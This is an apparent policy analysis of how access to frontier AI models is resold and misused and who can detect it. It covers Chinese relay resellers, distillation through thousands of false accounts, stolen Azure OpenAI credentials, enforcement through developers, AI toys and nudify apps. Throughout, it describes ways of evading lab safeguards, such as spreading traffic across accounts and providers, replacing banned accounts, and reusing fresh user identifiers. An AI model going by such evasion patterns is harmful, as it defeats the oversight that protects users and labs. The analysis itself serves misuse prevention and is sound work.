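No honest reseller could buy at the list price and sell that low. In *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026), an article in 中国新闻周刊 (*China Newsweek*), a relay operator said that a cost below a tenth of the official price generally points to illicit sources. Some relays also cheat their own customers by substituting a cheaper model or overstating their usage. Others sell customers' conversations. Liu Hanzhi, a doctoral student in California, and colleagues tested more than 400 relays and found nine that inserted malicious code into their responses.

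Outright criminals buy from a similar market. Google's threat researchers found dark-web markets selling access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at up to 97% off, according to a *Financial Times* story summarised in IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026). Some sellers promise a free replacement if the lab bans the first account. They can only afford that guarantee if new accounts cost very little, so banning accounts one at a time can't hurt the business much.

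American officials have mostly discussed relays as a tool of Chinese AI companies. In April 2026, a White House memo accused Chinese entities of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" for distillation. In the ChinaTalk essay *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Qian argues that this misreads the market, because the few labs that distil models are only some of the customers in a much larger public trade that serves anyone in China who wants better AI tools. The open advertising and retail prices support Qian's account, though a market with many ordinary buyers can still serve a few very large ones.

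### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic's February 2026 report is the most specific description of distillation through false accounts. In it, Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

That is an average of only about 670 exchanges per account, which a programmer using a coding assistant could reach in a few weeks. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, while the accounts used by the other two companies averaged fewer than 600. A limit on use per account might have caught Moonshot, but it would have missed most of the other accounts or blocked many honest customers.

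Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence, using network addresses, details attached to requests and, in some cases, evidence from other firms that had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, a coordinated switch that would be unlikely among ordinary customers.

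Anthropic's count of 16 million exchanges covers only those it detected and attributed. Anthropic reports that resellers spread their traffic across its API and other companies' cloud platforms. At the time, it didn't receive the prompts that customers sent through Bedrock, so the count may omit a good deal of cloud traffic. The count also doesn't measure how much the exchanges improved anyone's model. Anthropic has a stake in that question, because it used the same report to argue for export controls.

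One reseller's network held more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Individual accounts are hard to classify because the same account might carry both a student's homework questions and a rival lab's distillation requests.

Uren (2026) reports in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that Anthropic accused Alibaba in June of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models. The February publicity and bans evidently hadn't ended the problem.

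### What Team Cymru counted

Team Cymru, a company that analyses internet traffic, confirmed 10,867 relays over eight days of scanning, and the number later passed 80,000 (Markovic, 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China*). Those first 10,867 were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them.

Relay hosting is far more dispersed than payment processing was in the spam trade that Levchenko and colleagues studied, where three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the goods. If the largest host removed all of its relays, about nine in ten relays would remain. Nearly all the relays ran one of two programs by the same developer, but that concentration provides little leverage because the programs are public and users have already copied the newer one more than 8,000 times.

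The number of customers can't be inferred from the number of servers, because one relay might serve a few friends and another thousands of strangers. In a cluster of 304 relays hosted in the United States, Team Cymru saw connections from over 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong, or about 13 per relay. The rise in the server count from 10,867 to 80,000 also doesn't mean the market grew sevenfold, because a longer search finds more servers that already existed.

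Team Cymru's researchers could measure the traffic but couldn't read it. Seventeen relays sent about 81 gigabytes directly to Anthropic's API and received about 1.4 gigabytes back, a ratio of 58 to 1. Team Cymru thought the volume could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but it couldn't tell whether anyone was distilling a model. The ratio fits the use of coding assistants at least as well, since they often send long files and the earlier conversation with every request and get a short edit back, whereas someone collecting training data wants long answers.

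### What the US government alleged

The fullest official account is AA26-251A, a September 2026 US advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI on distillation by Chinese companies. The agencies accuse six companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, StepFun and Z.AI) of using millions of exchanges since at least late 2024 to collect billions of tokens from Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok.

According to the advisory, the companies reached the models through the labs' own APIs, cloud platforms, aggregators and relays, and divided the work among them so that no single provider would detect it. This is the clearest official statement that the campaigns exploited the supply chain's division among providers. The agencies also allege that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. If so, a company that Anthropic had barred obtained the output of a model that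 the US government had considered sensitive enough to withdraw from everyone.

The agencies' figures are too imprecise to establish how much the Chinese companies gained. The number of tokens is also a poor guide to their value. Ten billion would be less than a tenth of 1% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek reported using to train its V3 model, but DeepSeek also reported that about 800,000 well-chosen examples could give smaller models strong reasoning skills. A token count therefore can't prove the advisory's claim that distillation forms the "core" of these companies' development, though the claim could be true.

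Some of the advisory's details are also hard to reconcile. It lists four Claude models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. None of the four existed when R1 was first released in January 2025, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wasn't released until that September. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 during 2025, which may explain part of the list. The agencies also include gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot allegedly used, but OpenAI published that model for anyone to download, so using it required no false account.

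SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the advisory offers no direct evidence for its claim that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations the day after publication. The ministry said they had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral and widely used technique. Its response doesn't address the more specific charge of using false accounts, for which Anthropic's evidence is stronger.

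### When the account holder is the victim

A customer check can also fail when the account is genuine and its owner has done nothing wrong. In December 2024, Microsoft filed a lawsuit in federal court in Virginia against a group it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft, the group used stolen customer credentials to get into Azure OpenAI accounts, altered what the service would do, and resold access. Buyers used that access to make harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

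Microsoft knew who these customers were, but the thieves were using the customers' accounts, so a stricter identity check at sign-up would have made no difference. The useful signal was a change in behaviour, such as a business that had never made images suddenly producing thousands, and the business itself was well placed to recognise that something was wrong.

The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 Microsoft named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it had identified two more people in the United States. It divided the group into people who made the tools, people who adapted and supplied them, and people who used them. A lab that saw only the users would have kept banning them while the suppliers recruited more.

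Stolen access can also hide who is attacking other companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who, during several break-ins, stole AI keys, the codes that let software use an account. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Anyone tracing those attacks by the name on the account would have found an earlier victim.

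### What each company could see

Each authorised company had evidence about its own part of the chain, as did the businesses that hosted relays or took payments for them. Some entries in this table are inferred from how the routes work.

| Company | What it could see | What it couldn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | Accounts and prompts on its own service | The people behind a relay's accounts; prompts sent through Bedrock |
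| Cloud platform | Its own account holders and their volume of use | The same customer's accounts elsewhere |
| Aggregator | Its own customers and their requests | What those customers sent by other routes |
| Relay's hosting company | Who rented the server and how much data it moved | The content, if encrypted |
| Relay's payment company | Who paid the relay and how much | What the buyer asked the model |
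| Relay | Its customers' payments and prompts | What those customers sent through other sellers |

During the campaigns in Anthropic's February report, Bedrock stored nothing from Claude, so AWS couldn't search old prompts after Anthropic had worked out what to look for. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, lists the mixing of accounts and cloud platforms as a reason malicious use is hard to detect. Other companies that had noticed the same activity corroborated some of Anthropic's identifications, and the September advisory recommends that providers routinely share such evidence.

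Relays have the most complete view of customers and how they use the models, but they earn money by keeping that information from the labs. Shanghai lawyer Shao Shiwei told 中国新闻周刊 that some relays sell complete conversations, especially ones about programming, to AI companies as training data. China's security ministry made a similar allegation in June.

An AI company that buys those records gets Claude's answers without opening an account or sending Claude a request. The lab sees only real developers asking ordinary questions, so better checks on large users wouldn't find the buyer. Closing relays might reveal the buyer, and would at least cut off its supply of records.

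### Going after the resellers

Feldman calls the resellers' trade illegal and argues that the US government already has the tools to pursue them. Which tools apply depends on whose rule the reseller has broken, because breaking a company's rule isn't automatically a violation of export law. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) attributes the ban on Chinese users to the US government, but Anthropic and Feldman both describe bans imposed by the companies.

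Reselling access in breach of a provider's terms may still be a crime. An article in War on the Rocks argues that breaching a user agreement is usually a civil matter, but that a scheme that gains access through invented identities and systematic evasion falls under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and wire fraud law. This theory fits a relay with thousands of false accounts much better than it fits a start-up that sells leftover credits under its own name. The House committee wants the government to treat model extraction as industrial espionage, with heavier penalties, but concedes that existing law doesn't always reach newer kinds of conduct "cleanly".

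American prosecutors can't easily arrest people in China, but American courts have more power over the services that relays use, as the seizure in the Storm-2139 case showed. A similar action could disconnect the relays that Team Cymru found on American servers. Payments give American authorities some leverage too, but less. Chainalysis surveyed 100 relay services and found that 40% accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, which issuers can often freeze. Relays can also take WeChat or Alipay payments, which American courts would find much harder to stop.

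Chinese authorities are in a better position to act, and they have started to. The operator of a Shanghai relay announced in May that police had detained him for 37 days for illegally obtaining access to models. In June the security ministry warned the public about relays that leak data, substitute models or plant malicious code. One relay operator told the magazine that wholesalers had begun to refuse agents without the proper Chinese business registration, which is in effect a know-your-customer check inside the grey market. But China is protecting its own users, and may have little interest in enforcing Anthropic's regional ban.

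Tom Uren, who writes a security newsletter, doubts that American action will achieve much. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (May 2026), he predicted that the White House plan wouldn't frighten China's labs. War on the Rocks favours action, but also expects it to slow Chinese progress without stopping it. A delay can still be worth having, but it is a modest benefit if it requires identity checks on every honest customer.

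### Whether the bans create the market

Some of the demand for relays comes from the bans themselves, because people in China who would willingly pay Anthropic can't, so they pay a reseller instead. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reports that Anthropic has been more aggressive than other Western AI companies in closing accounts it suspects belong to people in China, and that users complain of losing access without warning. The article links this struggle over access to a thriving underground trade in accounts and, more recently, to the growth of relays.

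The discounts suggest that the bans only partly explain why customers buy from resellers. If Anthropic opened sales in China, the relay's $63 package would still cost $3,333 from Anthropic, so many customers would stay with the relay. The dark-web sellers and credit brokers also attract buyers who could open an account legally but want to pay less.

Even so, banning everyone in China makes the most serious misuse harder to find. It pushes students and small businesses onto the same relays as AI companies collecting training data, whose requests are then hidden among the ordinary ones. Allowing identified individuals to buy directly, while still barring large AI companies, would leave fewer ordinary requests in the relays. But the lab would then have to tell independent programmers from employees buying for a company, which it can't do from an ID card alone.

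## How app developers are asked to police their own users

Labs leave several enforcement tasks to app developers, who know their users best. For example, OpenAI recommends that developers show it which requests come from the same person, without revealing who that person is. An honest developer can do this, whereas a relay hides its customers from the lab.

### What labs ask for

OpenAI's *Safety best practices* is mostly a list of recommendations. OpenAI says developers should generally make users register and log in, and that asking for a credit card or ID reduces the risk further. It also advises developers to try to break their own product, limit how much text users can enter, and give users a way to report problems to a person. OpenAI offers a free moderation tool that scores text for unsafe content. It says apps for minors should follow separate guidance on users under 18.

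Anthropic has more specific expectations for products that children use. It tells the developers of these products to add safeguards such as age checks, content filters and monitoring, and to disclose that users are talking to an AI. It says it will audit them periodically. If a developer has a high violation rate, Anthropic may first ask it to adopt the recommended safeguards, and may suspend it if it refuses or the violations continue. Google forbids developers to use its models in products for minors.

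Labs check most of this after launch, if at all. The developer of an ordinary app can start selling it without showing the lab the finished product. OpenAI does require advance approval for its specialist cybersecurity models, and each approval covers a particular customer, project and product.

### One identifier for each user

Suppose the developer of a study app with 5,000 students buys access directly from OpenAI. Every request arrives under the developer's account. To distinguish the students, the developer can run each student's email address through a hash function, which always turns the same address into the same string of characters, and attach that string to the student's requests. OpenAI calls this string a safety identifier and can use it to see whether 40 alarming requests came from one student or 40 different students.

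The identifier is a pseudonym and doesn't guarantee anonymity, because anyone who has a student's email address and knows the hashing method can calculate the same string. The identifier also works mainly within one app, because a student who uses two apps will have different identifiers unless both developers hash the same address in the same way.

Developers can pass identifiers through another intermediary, such as an aggregator. Vercel's *Safety identifiers*, part of its aggregator's documentation, shows how to include them in requests to OpenAI's models.

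OpenAI recommends user identifiers but doesn't require them, and it has to trust the developer to assign them honestly. A dishonest developer could attach a new identifier to every request, making one heavy user look like thousands of people. Identifiers therefore do little to expose a dishonest developer, though they help a lab work with an honest one.

### When one user misuses the app

Suppose one of the 5,000 students keeps asking how to make a toxin. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a system, introduced with GPT-5, in which a classifier grades each request for risk. If the developer's account repeatedly reaches a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the developer's access to the model, and all 5,000 students lose the app.

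Identifiers let OpenAI act against the one student. It may delay the student's answers while it runs more checks, and it blocks the identifier if it is highly confident of a violation. The developer then has to stop the student from getting a new identifier by opening another account. OpenAI can't currently unblock an individual identifier, so a student it wrongly blocked over a chemistry assignment would need a new one, as would a student trying to evade a justified block.

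OpenAI's rules for suspicious cybersecurity work are more forgiving. Its *Cybersecurity checks* describes temporary loss of access, with human review and warnings before OpenAI cuts off an individual user. Developers can appeal through customer support. If the developer has zero data retention, OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious requests, sometimes partway through an answer.

On Bedrock, AWS asks the developer to do more of the investigation. AWS's *Designing trust and safety into Amazon Bedrock powered applications* says that an abuse report includes the IDs of a small sample of suspicious prompts. The developer should acknowledge the report within 24 hours, look for a wider pattern, fix the cause and report back. If it thinks nothing was wrong, it should explain why and include example prompts where possible. But Bedrock's logging is off by default, so a developer that never turned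 it on can't look up those prompts unless its own app saved them.

| Arrangement | First response | If the problem continues |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, no identifiers | Error and warning email | The whole app loses access |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, with identifiers | Delayed answers for the suspected user | That user loses access; repeated violations can still cost the whole app its access |
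| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Temporary limit on access | One user or the whole app loses access for a time |
| Bedrock | Abuse report with sample prompt IDs | AWS can suspend the developer's account |
| Anthropic, products for minors | Request to adopt safeguards | Anthropic can suspend or close the account |

Suspending the whole app is unfair to the other 4,999 students, but the threat gives the developer a strong reason to find the student responsible. Popular apps are at the greatest risk of suspension. If one user in 10,000 misuses a model in a given month, an app with 1,000 users has about a 10% chance of having at least one, while an app with 50,000 is almost certain to. A lab that counted violations without adjusting for an app's size would penalize developers for having more users. OpenAI's documentation mentions "high thresholds" without giving numbers, so developers can't tell whether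 OpenAI adjusts for size.

### The FoloToy bear

These procedures are designed for cases where the user is the problem, but the product itself can be unsafe. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported on Kumma, a $99 teddy bear sold by the Singapore company FoloToy that ran on an OpenAI model. Its researchers found that the bear would explain how to light a match, suggest where to find knives and pills, and discuss sexual fetishes at length.

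OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) reports that OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, and FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its AI toys. The suspension came after PIRG's report, although conversations with FoloToy's bear had been passing through OpenAI's model. A classifier would have had trouble judging some of these conversations without knowing the product, because a sexual conversation that is unacceptable in a toy might be allowed in an app for adults.

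A lab could learn what a developer plans to build, and whether it is for minors, by asking. In March 2026 PIRG tested whether labs did ask, applying as "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", according to Gadget Review's *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked no substantive questions and required little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the developer planned to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each.

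Anthropic can use honest answers to its question to identify which accounts need closer attention. A toymaker could lie, but the lie would give Anthropic a simple reason to close the account. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote PIRG's report, said an AI company should at least have a list of everyone who says they want to make a product for children.

OpenAI has said that toymakers are responsible for keeping minors safe. Cross replied that this leaves child safety to "unvetted third parties". OpenAI is right that the toymaker can best design filters for a particular toy, but OpenAI should still ask who its customers are, which takes almost no effort.

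PIRG also found signs that bans are hard to enforce. FoloToy still advertised GPT-5.1 after its suspension, though OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked. FoloToy may have made a false claim, opened an account under another name, or bought access through another company. PIRG also found at least five toys whose sellers claimed to use Google's Gemini, which Google bans from products for minors. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that OpenAI said it had seen no API activity from the domain of Alilo, whose toy rabbit also gave sexual answers. Neither parents nor the lab can easily tell from a toy's packaging which account, if any, supplies its model.

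### The second round of toy tests

PIRG tested seven AI toys in 2026, with mixed results. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) describes a toy panda from GoLabs that listed ten places to look for knives. Alilo's rabbit gave sexually explicit answers for the second year in a row, even though the company had promised a detailed review. The filters on both toys became less reliable in longer conversations, so a short test before launch could have missed the problem.

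FoloToy's bear had begun ending inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Two companies are too few to show that suspension caused the improvement, but FoloToy's results show that a small toymaker can build filters that work in testing.

On November 23, more than 150 organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for children. Amazon then removed toys from at least eight brands and says brands must now get approval before selling AI toys (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). Fairplay, one of the groups behind the letter, said Amazon had missed a few toys and eBay had not taken similar action. California and New York have gone further and passed temporary bans on selling many such toys, starting in early 2027.

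A shop can inspect the listing and the age on the box, but it doesn't see the conversations children have with the toy. Even the listings were unreliable, because many promoted toys for children as young as three while giving an age setting of 16 to 18. Amazon also removed Miko, which says PIRG named it the platform with the most consistent safety guardrails. If that's correct, Amazon removed one of the safer products along with the worst ones, which is the kind of over-exclusion that liability scholars worry about.

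### Custom GPTs in OpenAI's store

OpenAI has also run a store for custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions and offer to others. In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) tested 782 of them in the categories of romance, cybersecurity and academic work. Their software wrote prompts designed to draw out violations of OpenAI's policies, and a language model judged the answers, finding signs of non-compliance in 58.7% of the GPTs.

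The researchers covered only three categories and pushed the GPTs to misbehave, so that result isn't an estimate for the whole store. They found that most of the problems came from the underlying model, not from the creator's changes. In those cases, OpenAI can fix the problem once for everyone, so asking thousands of creators to police it makes little sense.

Other violations were visible without any testing. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) found several "girlfriend" chatbots by searching the store for that word, although OpenAI banned GPTs made for romantic relationships. The paper doesn't give a violation rate. *LLM Platform Security* (2023) found plugins in OpenAI's store that appeared to break simple rules, such as a ban on using "ChatGPT" in a plugin's name. OpenAI could have caught many of these by reading the listings before publishing them.

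Data collection is harder to check, and a user chatting with a GPT would have little reason to notice it. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) gathered 119,274 GPTs and 4,592 Actions, which connect GPTs to outside services so they can exchange data. Nearly half the Actions collected at least five kinds of data, and several collected sensitive information such as passwords, which OpenAI prohibits. The researchers used a language model to compare the Actions' data collection with their privacy policies and found that only 5.8% clearly disclosed what they collected.

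### Apps that undress people in photographs

Apple and Google have far more experience than OpenAI in reviewing other companies' software, and both prohibit "nudify" apps, which make sexual images from photographs of clothed people. In October 2026, *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids*, by the advocacy group Tech Transparency Project, reported finding 135 such apps in their stores through four test accounts, each set up for a 13-year-old boy. The researchers tried the apps on AI-generated pictures of women rather than photographs of real people.

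Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps on Apple and Google Teen Accounts* (2026) reports that parental controls blocked some of the apps, but the Apple account with controls could still download 24 and the Google account 51, with no request for a parent's approval. Apple and Google had largely left age ratings to the developers, and so relied on bad developers for part of the check on their own apps, even though developers can reach more customers by choosing a low rating.

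The group calculated that the 135 apps had been downloaded 5.5 billion times and had earned $3.9 billion. Neither figure measures misuse, and the average of about 41 million downloads per app suggests that many are popular photo or video tools with plenty of innocent users. The count also includes apps that could add bikini or lingerie images without generating nudity, according to EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026). An earlier count in 2026 found about 38 apps with 483 million downloads, but the searches were different, so the two totals don't show how fast the problem grew.

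Apple's and Google's app stores have removed apps after outsiders identified them. In July, San Francisco's city attorney sent both companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). Apple then took down several (Pal, 2026, *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*). The Tech Transparency Project found that apps already installed on its test phones kept working after the stores removed them.

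Review before launch can also fail when a developer disguises the product. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a network of more than 400 apps and websites in which apps appeared to be harmless tools but showed a deepfake interface after installation. AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026) reports that Apple removed 19 apps from the network. To catch such apps, a store would have to keep testing them after approval, from an ordinary customer's phone.

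### When platforms enforce their rules

Apple's history suggests why outside pressure had so much effect. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Bendix and MacKay, 2022) traces how Apple and Facebook responded between 2010 and 2020 when the FTC told them to police app developers.

Apple had a problem with free children's games that sold extras inside the game. For 15 minutes after a parent typed in a password, a child could buy things without entering it again, and one child spent $2,600 on a single game. Apple took 30% of developers' sales, including these purchases. The FTC warned the app stores in early 2012, but ten months later the share of children's games in Apple's store that had in-app purchases had risen from 11% to 30%.

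Parents saw the charges on their bills, complained, spoke to reporters and sued. Apple settled the lawsuit in 2013 and began explaining the purchases more clearly. In 2014 it agreed to pay $32.5 million in compensation and accepted a 20-year order. Bendix and MacKay conclude that Apple enforced the rules carefully from then on.

Facebook let outside developers' apps collect personal data about users' friends as well as the users themselves. It continued to allow this for some developers after the FTC ordered it to check how developers protected the data it gave them. About 270,000 people took a personality test linked to the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica, which obtained data on roughly 87 million of their friends, most of whom had no way of knowing. Facebook suspended the firm in 2018, after major newspapers published insiders' accounts, and the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019.

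Bendix and MacKay argue that platforms police developers when they expect victims to notice the harm and complain publicly. They studied only two companies, so they can't rule out other explanations. For example, enforcement would have cost Facebook more, because data sharing was more central to its business than children's games were to Apple's. But their account fits the later AI cases fairly well. OpenAI acted on the FoloToy bear after a consumer group publicised the conversations, while the Actions that gathered undisclosed data caused no similar outcry.

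Nudify apps fall somewhere between the two. A girl who finds a fake image of herself at school has good reason to complain, but she may not know which app made it. The store then learns of a general problem but not which developer to remove. It may also lose money if it looks hard for offenders. At a 30% commission, the 135 apps' revenue would have brought the two stores about $1.2 billion, though much of that would have come from innocent uses.

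### Sites that distribute the models themselves

*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale, 2024) examines incidents at Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, sites where people upload AI models for others to download. Moderating these sites is harder than moderating an app store, which can at least open an app and see what it does.

They mainly argue that a model is both a tool and a container for content. A site can compare an uploaded photograph with a list of illegal images, but an image model may produce an illegal picture only when given a particular prompt, and the same model may have thousands of harmless uses. The site usually can't see what people do after downloading a model, so it has to judge the model from its description, its training data or a few trial prompts.

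Gorwa and Veale describe four kinds of response: licences that forbid certain uses, limits on who can get a model, automated moderation, and rules developed openly with the site's users. They consider all four limited. A licence, for example, forbids uses but gives the site no way to see whether users comply. Gorwa and Veale still think regulators could usefully act through these sites, provided the sites have the resources to make careful and proportionate decisions.

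### What a small developer can manage

An app developer that sells access to a lab's model sees more than one of these sites, much as a payment facilitator sees its own merchants. But it may have very few people to act on what it sees. Suppose a company with two employees handles 20,000 requests a day, and its moderation tool flags 0.5% of them, or 100. At three minutes each, reviewing them takes five hours a day. If only two of the flagged requests are harmful, nearly all of that time goes to false alarms.

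The company could block every flagged request automatically, which would cost little but would turn away about 98 honest requests a day. Or it could review only users with several flags, which would miss anyone who asks only once. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* allows for such limits by suggesting basic measures first and others for when developers "are ready to do more".

Small developers also have less data than the lab. A new trick for getting around a model's safeguards may appear in hundreds of apps, but each developer sees only its own users' attempts. The lab can recognise the trick across all of its direct customers and update its classifier once. However, the developer knows more about the context of a request, such as whether a question about poisons came from a toxicology student or from someone using a recipe app.

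Developers can use that context only if they know which requests caused the trouble and what standard those requests failed. Anthropic's guidance for products serving minors refers to a "high violation rate" without giving a number. In *Urgent response to API policy warning need clarification*, a reply of uncertain origin to a developer who had received a warning, the writer declines to give details of the requests and lists general possible causes, such as users' inputs or a lack of safeguards. This is weak evidence of how labs usually treat developers, but a developer who got such a reply would have to search all of its traffic for the requests.

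Labs have a reason to keep some details private, because a dishonest developer could learn from a published threshold how much misuse it can get away with. They could still tell a warned developer which requests caused the warning, as AWS does with its sample of prompt IDs. A dishonest developer would learn something from that too, but only about requests it had already sent.

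## Who can detect misuse most cheaply

A two-person app company that reviews 100 flags a day to find two harmful requests spends most of its review time on false alarms. Because misuse is rare everywhere in the supply chain, the company that can detect it at the lowest cost is often the one with the information to clear innocent customers quickly. That is the company running the model when a request is plainly harmful, and usually the app developer when a request is suspicious only from certain people. Calabresi's "cheapest cost avoider" therefore depends on the kind of misuse, and there may not be one when the misuse is spread across several companies.

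### What detection costs

To detect misuse, a company needs data that could reveal it, a classifier to sort through the data and people to check what the classifier flags. The company also loses business when it wrongly refuses an honest customer, and the harm from misuse continues until it acts. The table compares the three main parties on each of these points. Some of the comparison is inferred from how the routes work.

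| Cost | Lab | Cloud platform | App developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data | Has everything sent to it directly, but little from Bedrock | Has everything its customers send, but often can't tell an app's users apart | Has its own users' names and history, but nothing from other apps |
| Classifier quality | Knows its model best and learns from all its direct customers | Can compare many customers across several labs' models | Usually relies on someone else's classifier |
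| Human review | Has specialists, who may lack context | Has staff, who may have to ask the customer for context | Knows the context, but may have almost no staff |
| Wrongful refusals | Closing an account can shut down a whole app | Closing an account can shut down a whole app | Can block one user |
| Delay | Can act at once on direct traffic | Can act at once | Can stop a request before sending it on |

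*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists six kinds of data that can help detect misuse: the prompt, the model's first answer, the rest of the conversation, the user's earlier conversations, other users' conversations and background information about the user. When an app uses a model through Amazon Bedrock, no company has all six, because the app developer lacks other apps' conversations and AWS lacks background information about the user.

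Large companies have an advantage in building classifiers. Suppose a good one costs $1 million a year to build and maintain (an illustrative figure). A lab with 10 billion requests a year would pay a hundredth of a cent per request. An app developer with 20,000 requests a day would pay about 14 cents per request, which may be more than the answer costs. It makes sense for a lab to build the classifier and let developers use it, as OpenAI does with its free moderation tool.

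Human review favours an honest developer, which already knows context that a lab's specialist might spend half an hour looking for.

### What billing records can reveal

The cheapest data to use are those a company already collects for billing. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) explored how cloud companies could use such records to find misuse, mainly of facial recognition. A company that charges per image already knows how many images each customer sends, and a very high rate might mean the customer is watching a whole population.

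Some of the other warning signs they proposed, such as repeated searches for one person or protest placards in the same pictures as faces, require more intrusive data. They also suggested comparing each customer with its own past and with other customers, which might reveal kinds of misuse that nobody had thought to look for.

*Monitoring AI Services for Misuse*, a later conference poster by Javadi, Norval and colleagues, tried out two of these ideas. A face service turns each face into a set of numbers, and the researchers grouped similar sets to estimate how many different people a customer had analysed. They also grouped customers by their patterns of use to find unusual ones. They found that both methods could help a provider decide where to look more closely.

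Billing records are less useful for detecting misuse of language models, because a birthday poem and a phishing email can cost the same. Even very heavy use can be ambiguous. Anthropic reports that a distillation campaign by Alibaba peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That is roughly 850 a day per account, which a programmer running several coding agents could plausibly reach too.

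*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) similarly questions whether cloud companies would notice someone searching software for weaknesses. That person may use a lot of computing, but perhaps not enough to stand out from other customers. The paper suggests an automated system that keeps and inspects particular logs only when a very precise test indicates serious misuse, such as work on a pathogen.

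Reading content also creates legal problems. Javadi and colleagues pointed out that under European data protection law, a provider would probably need people's explicit consent to process sensitive data for monitoring. But it couldn't tell which data were sensitive, or whose they were, without processing them first. EU law at the time also protected hosting companies only while they didn't know about illegal material, so a provider might prefer not to look for it.

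### Finding 100 accounts in a million

There is very little public data on costs. Javadi and colleagues left the overhead of monitoring for future research to measure. Six years later, Anthropic's September threat report describes in detail what attackers did, but gives no figures for how many flags its staff reviewed, how many were false, or what the work cost. Academic studies mostly measure accuracy, and sometimes delay or computing, but not reviewers' wages. The numbers in this example are therefore illustrative.

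Suppose a company has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are misused. Its content classifier catches 90% of the misused accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. That produces 90 true flags and about 10,000 false ones. If reviewing each flag costs $20, the company spends about $202,000, or $2,240 for each misused account it finds.

Now suppose the company also has an identity signal, such as a payment card that doesn't match the customer's stated country. This signal catches 80% of misused accounts and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. By itself it would be worse than the classifier. But if the two signals are independent and the company reviews only accounts flagged by both, it will review 72 misused accounts and about 500 honest ones.

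| What the company reviews | Misused accounts found | Honest accounts flagged | Total cost | Cost per case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All content flags | 90 | About 10,000 | About $202,000 | About $2,240 |
| Accounts with both flags, if the signals are independent | 72 | About 500 | About $11,400 | About $160 |
| Accounts with both flags, if honest customers often trip both | 72 | About 4,000 | About $81,400 | About $1,130 |

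This saving means missing 18 more misused accounts. Reviewing all the content flags would find them for an extra $190,000, or about $10,600 each. That's far too much to spend on catching a spammer, but it's well worth paying if one of the 18 is planning an attack on a hospital.

The last row of the table assumes that both signals tend to flag the same honest people. A freelance security tester, for example, might trigger the classifier by asking about break-ins for work, and the identity signal by connecting through a private network and paying with a new company's card. If the identity signal flags 40% rather than 5% of the honest accounts that the classifier has flagged, the cost per case rises sevenfold.

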